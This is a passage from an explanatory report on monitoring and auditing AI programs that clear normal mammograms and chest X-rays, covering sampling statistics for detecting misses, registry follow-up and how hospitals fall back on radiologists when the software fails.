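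Breast-screening readers are unlikely to get close to that. In the German screening study, the program tagged 57 per cent of mammograms as normal. If nobody read those, the cancer rate among the rest would rise from about six to about 14 per 1,000, and readers would still spend nearly all their time on healthy women. The danger is greater for hospital X-rays. In the Dutch study by Schalekamp and colleagues, 29 per cent of the X-rays were normal. At the cautious threshold, 17 per cent of those left for a radiologist would have been normal, and at the maker's default only 4 per cent, or 37 of 917. Those 37 would also have given radiologists poor practice at recognising normal X-rays, since the program had found something odd in each.

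Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some cleared X-rays back into radiologists' lists. The hospital should leave these unmarked, like the ones that patients ask a person to read. But reading them uses up the time that clearance was meant to save. At the hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a day and can read 650, radiologists already read 640, including those that patients ask for and 20 cleared X-rays re-read as a check. Those 20 come to one or two a day for each of the 13 radiologists, and the hospital has room for only ten more.

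Trainees need normal X-rays even more, because they have yet to learn what normal looks like. Nash and colleagues propose teaching lists of selected normal cases, or having trainees write a second report on X-rays that the program has cleared. The second reports would also help check the program, provided a consultant looked at any disagreement. A hospital can build teaching lists from old X-rays of patients whose later health it knows, so trainees can learn from the right answer and no patient has to wait while they practise.

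Vasilev and colleagues argue, by contrast, that reading one normal X-ray after another may cause radiologists to miss disease. The Swedish result fits this, since readers found a much smaller share of cancers when cancers were rare. A good practice list should therefore include enough disease to keep readers alert, but not so much that they start to expect it.

### Noticing that the program has failed

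A hospital also has to know when its readers should take over, and Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, is meant to detect this. It tracks each site's cancer detection, recall, daily results and *operating point* (the balance between catching cancers and raising false alarms), as well as changes in the mammography machines and software faults. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every mammogram. Vara compares this to pilots taking over from an autopilot, and says it has tracked every case since 2019. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that customers can have the monitoring even if their radiologists still read every mammogram.

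A new machine is obvious at once, but a fall in cancer detection takes much longer to notice. Suppose a site screens 2,500 women a month and normally finds 15 cancers. If a fault made it miss one in five of those, it would find about 12, and chance alone often produces a month like that. The site might need most of a year to be sure that detection had fallen. Tighter limits would catch the fault sooner but would also send sites with no fault back to full reading more often. Vara's announcement doesn't give the limits it uses.

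Chest X-ray departments could check the program more directly by having radiologists re-read a random sample of cleared X-rays, as Nash and colleagues propose. If the program is wrong about a share *p* of the X-rays it clears, the chance of finding no mistake in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

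(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent, or one in 1,000, takes 3,000 X-rays without a single miss. If radiologists check 20 a day, that takes 150 working days, or about seven months. In that time the program would clear 60,000 X-rays, and at a miss rate of 0.1 per cent it would wrongly clear about 60 patients. If the radiologists found one miss, the hospital would need about 4,740 X-rays in total to support the same claim. It would have to restart the count for a new version of the software.

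Checking twenty X-rays a day works much better for catching a serious breakdown. If the miss rate suddenly rose to 1 per cent, the radiologists would probably find a miss within a week or two, and would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one within 15 working days.

Breast screening needs far larger samples because cancer is rare among the women a program clears. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* estimates that a program set to clear 17 per cent of mammograms would miss about 0.3 cancers in every 1,000 it cleared. To show that the rate was no higher than that, radiologists would have to re-read 10,000 cleared mammograms without finding any cancer. At 20 a day, that would take two years, and they would probably find at least one cancer in that time.

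The formula also holds only if the radiologists catch every mistake in their sample. If they catch only a share *q* of the program's misses, the upper limit becomes 3/(*nq*).

| Share of the program's misses that the auditors catch | Upper limit after 3,000 X-rays with no miss found | Days needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 150 |
| 72% | 0.14% | 208 |
| 50% | 0.20% | 300 |
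| 25% | 0.40% | 600 |

The 72 per cent is the Danish radiologists' rate for all abnormal chest X-rays, and they would probably catch fewer of those that a program had missed. In the LungIMPACT trial, the program found nothing abnormal on the X-rays of 55 people with lung cancer, and human readers also found nothing abnormal on 33 of those X-rays. An audit that relied on the human readers' reports would have counted those 33 as correctly cleared. Having two auditors read each X-ray independently would help but would double the cost, and both could still miss the same faint tumours.

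Hospitals also need to find out what happened to the patients. A cancer registry recorded which women were diagnosed with cancer in the next two years, so the Swedish researchers knew that ordinary screening had caught only 61 per cent of the cancers in their sample. A hospital could check its cleared patients against the same kind of registry, and against its own admissions for illnesses such as pneumonia. When a cleared patient turns out to be ill, a radiologist should check whether the disease was visible in the old image.

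Follow-up does not depend on one reader's eyesight, but it is slow and leaves out patients who move away or go to another hospital. A hospital can learn from the random sample within weeks that something has gone badly wrong, but only follow-up can show how many patients the program and the auditors both missed.

### Who takes over

When a breast-screening site goes back to full reading, radiologists have to read the mammograms that the program would have cleared. At the German rate of 57 per cent, a site that screens 2,500 women a month would have to read about 1,400 more women's mammograms, each twice. This would take about 100 hours a month at the Swedish speed of 29 readings an hour. If the fault began three months before anyone noticed it, radiologists should also re-read the roughly 4,300 mammograms that the program cleared during those months, which would take another 300 hours.

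A neighbouring site could probably lend the radiologists for that, unless it had the same problem. A bad software update, a security flaw or the loss of a certificate could stop the program everywhere at once. Vara says it handles more than 250,000 screenings a month. If all those sites used autonomous clearance and lost it together, they would need almost 10,000 extra hours of reading a month, the full working time of about 70 radiologists. Hospitals that had cut those posts couldn't rehire quickly. They could move radiologists from CT and MRI scans, which would make those patients wait longer, or use outside reporting companies, which every other hospital would be calling too. The cheapest reserve is probably radiologists whose usual work can wait and who still read some screening mammograms every week.

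Falling back on human readers can be hard even when there are enough skilled ones. In May 2021, criminals attacked Ireland's public health service with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The service shut down all its computer systems to contain the attack, including the national archive that held most public hospitals' scans. The attack did not involve AI, and Ireland still had its skilled radiologists, but they had to view new images on the scanners' own screens, usually without earlier scans for comparison, and write their reports by hand. Hospitals kept emergency imaging going and cancelled many routine appointments. The attackers handed over a key to unlock the files within a week, but the health service needed until September to restore nearly all its systems.

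A hospital that relies on a program to clear X-rays would face the same difficulties with fewer people. An outside reporting company would be little help if the images couldn't leave the building. The hospital would need paper request forms, a way to view images without the network, and somebody to telephone urgent results to doctors. It would also have to decide in advance whose X-rays to read first, because the program wouldn't be there to sort them.

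Hospitals can find out whether such a plan works only by trying it. Switching the program off for a day would leave the example hospital with 350 unread X-rays. It could read only ten extra a day, so catching up would take 35 working days. It could instead switch the program off for one clinic's X-rays at a time, and record how long those patients waited and what the radiologists missed.
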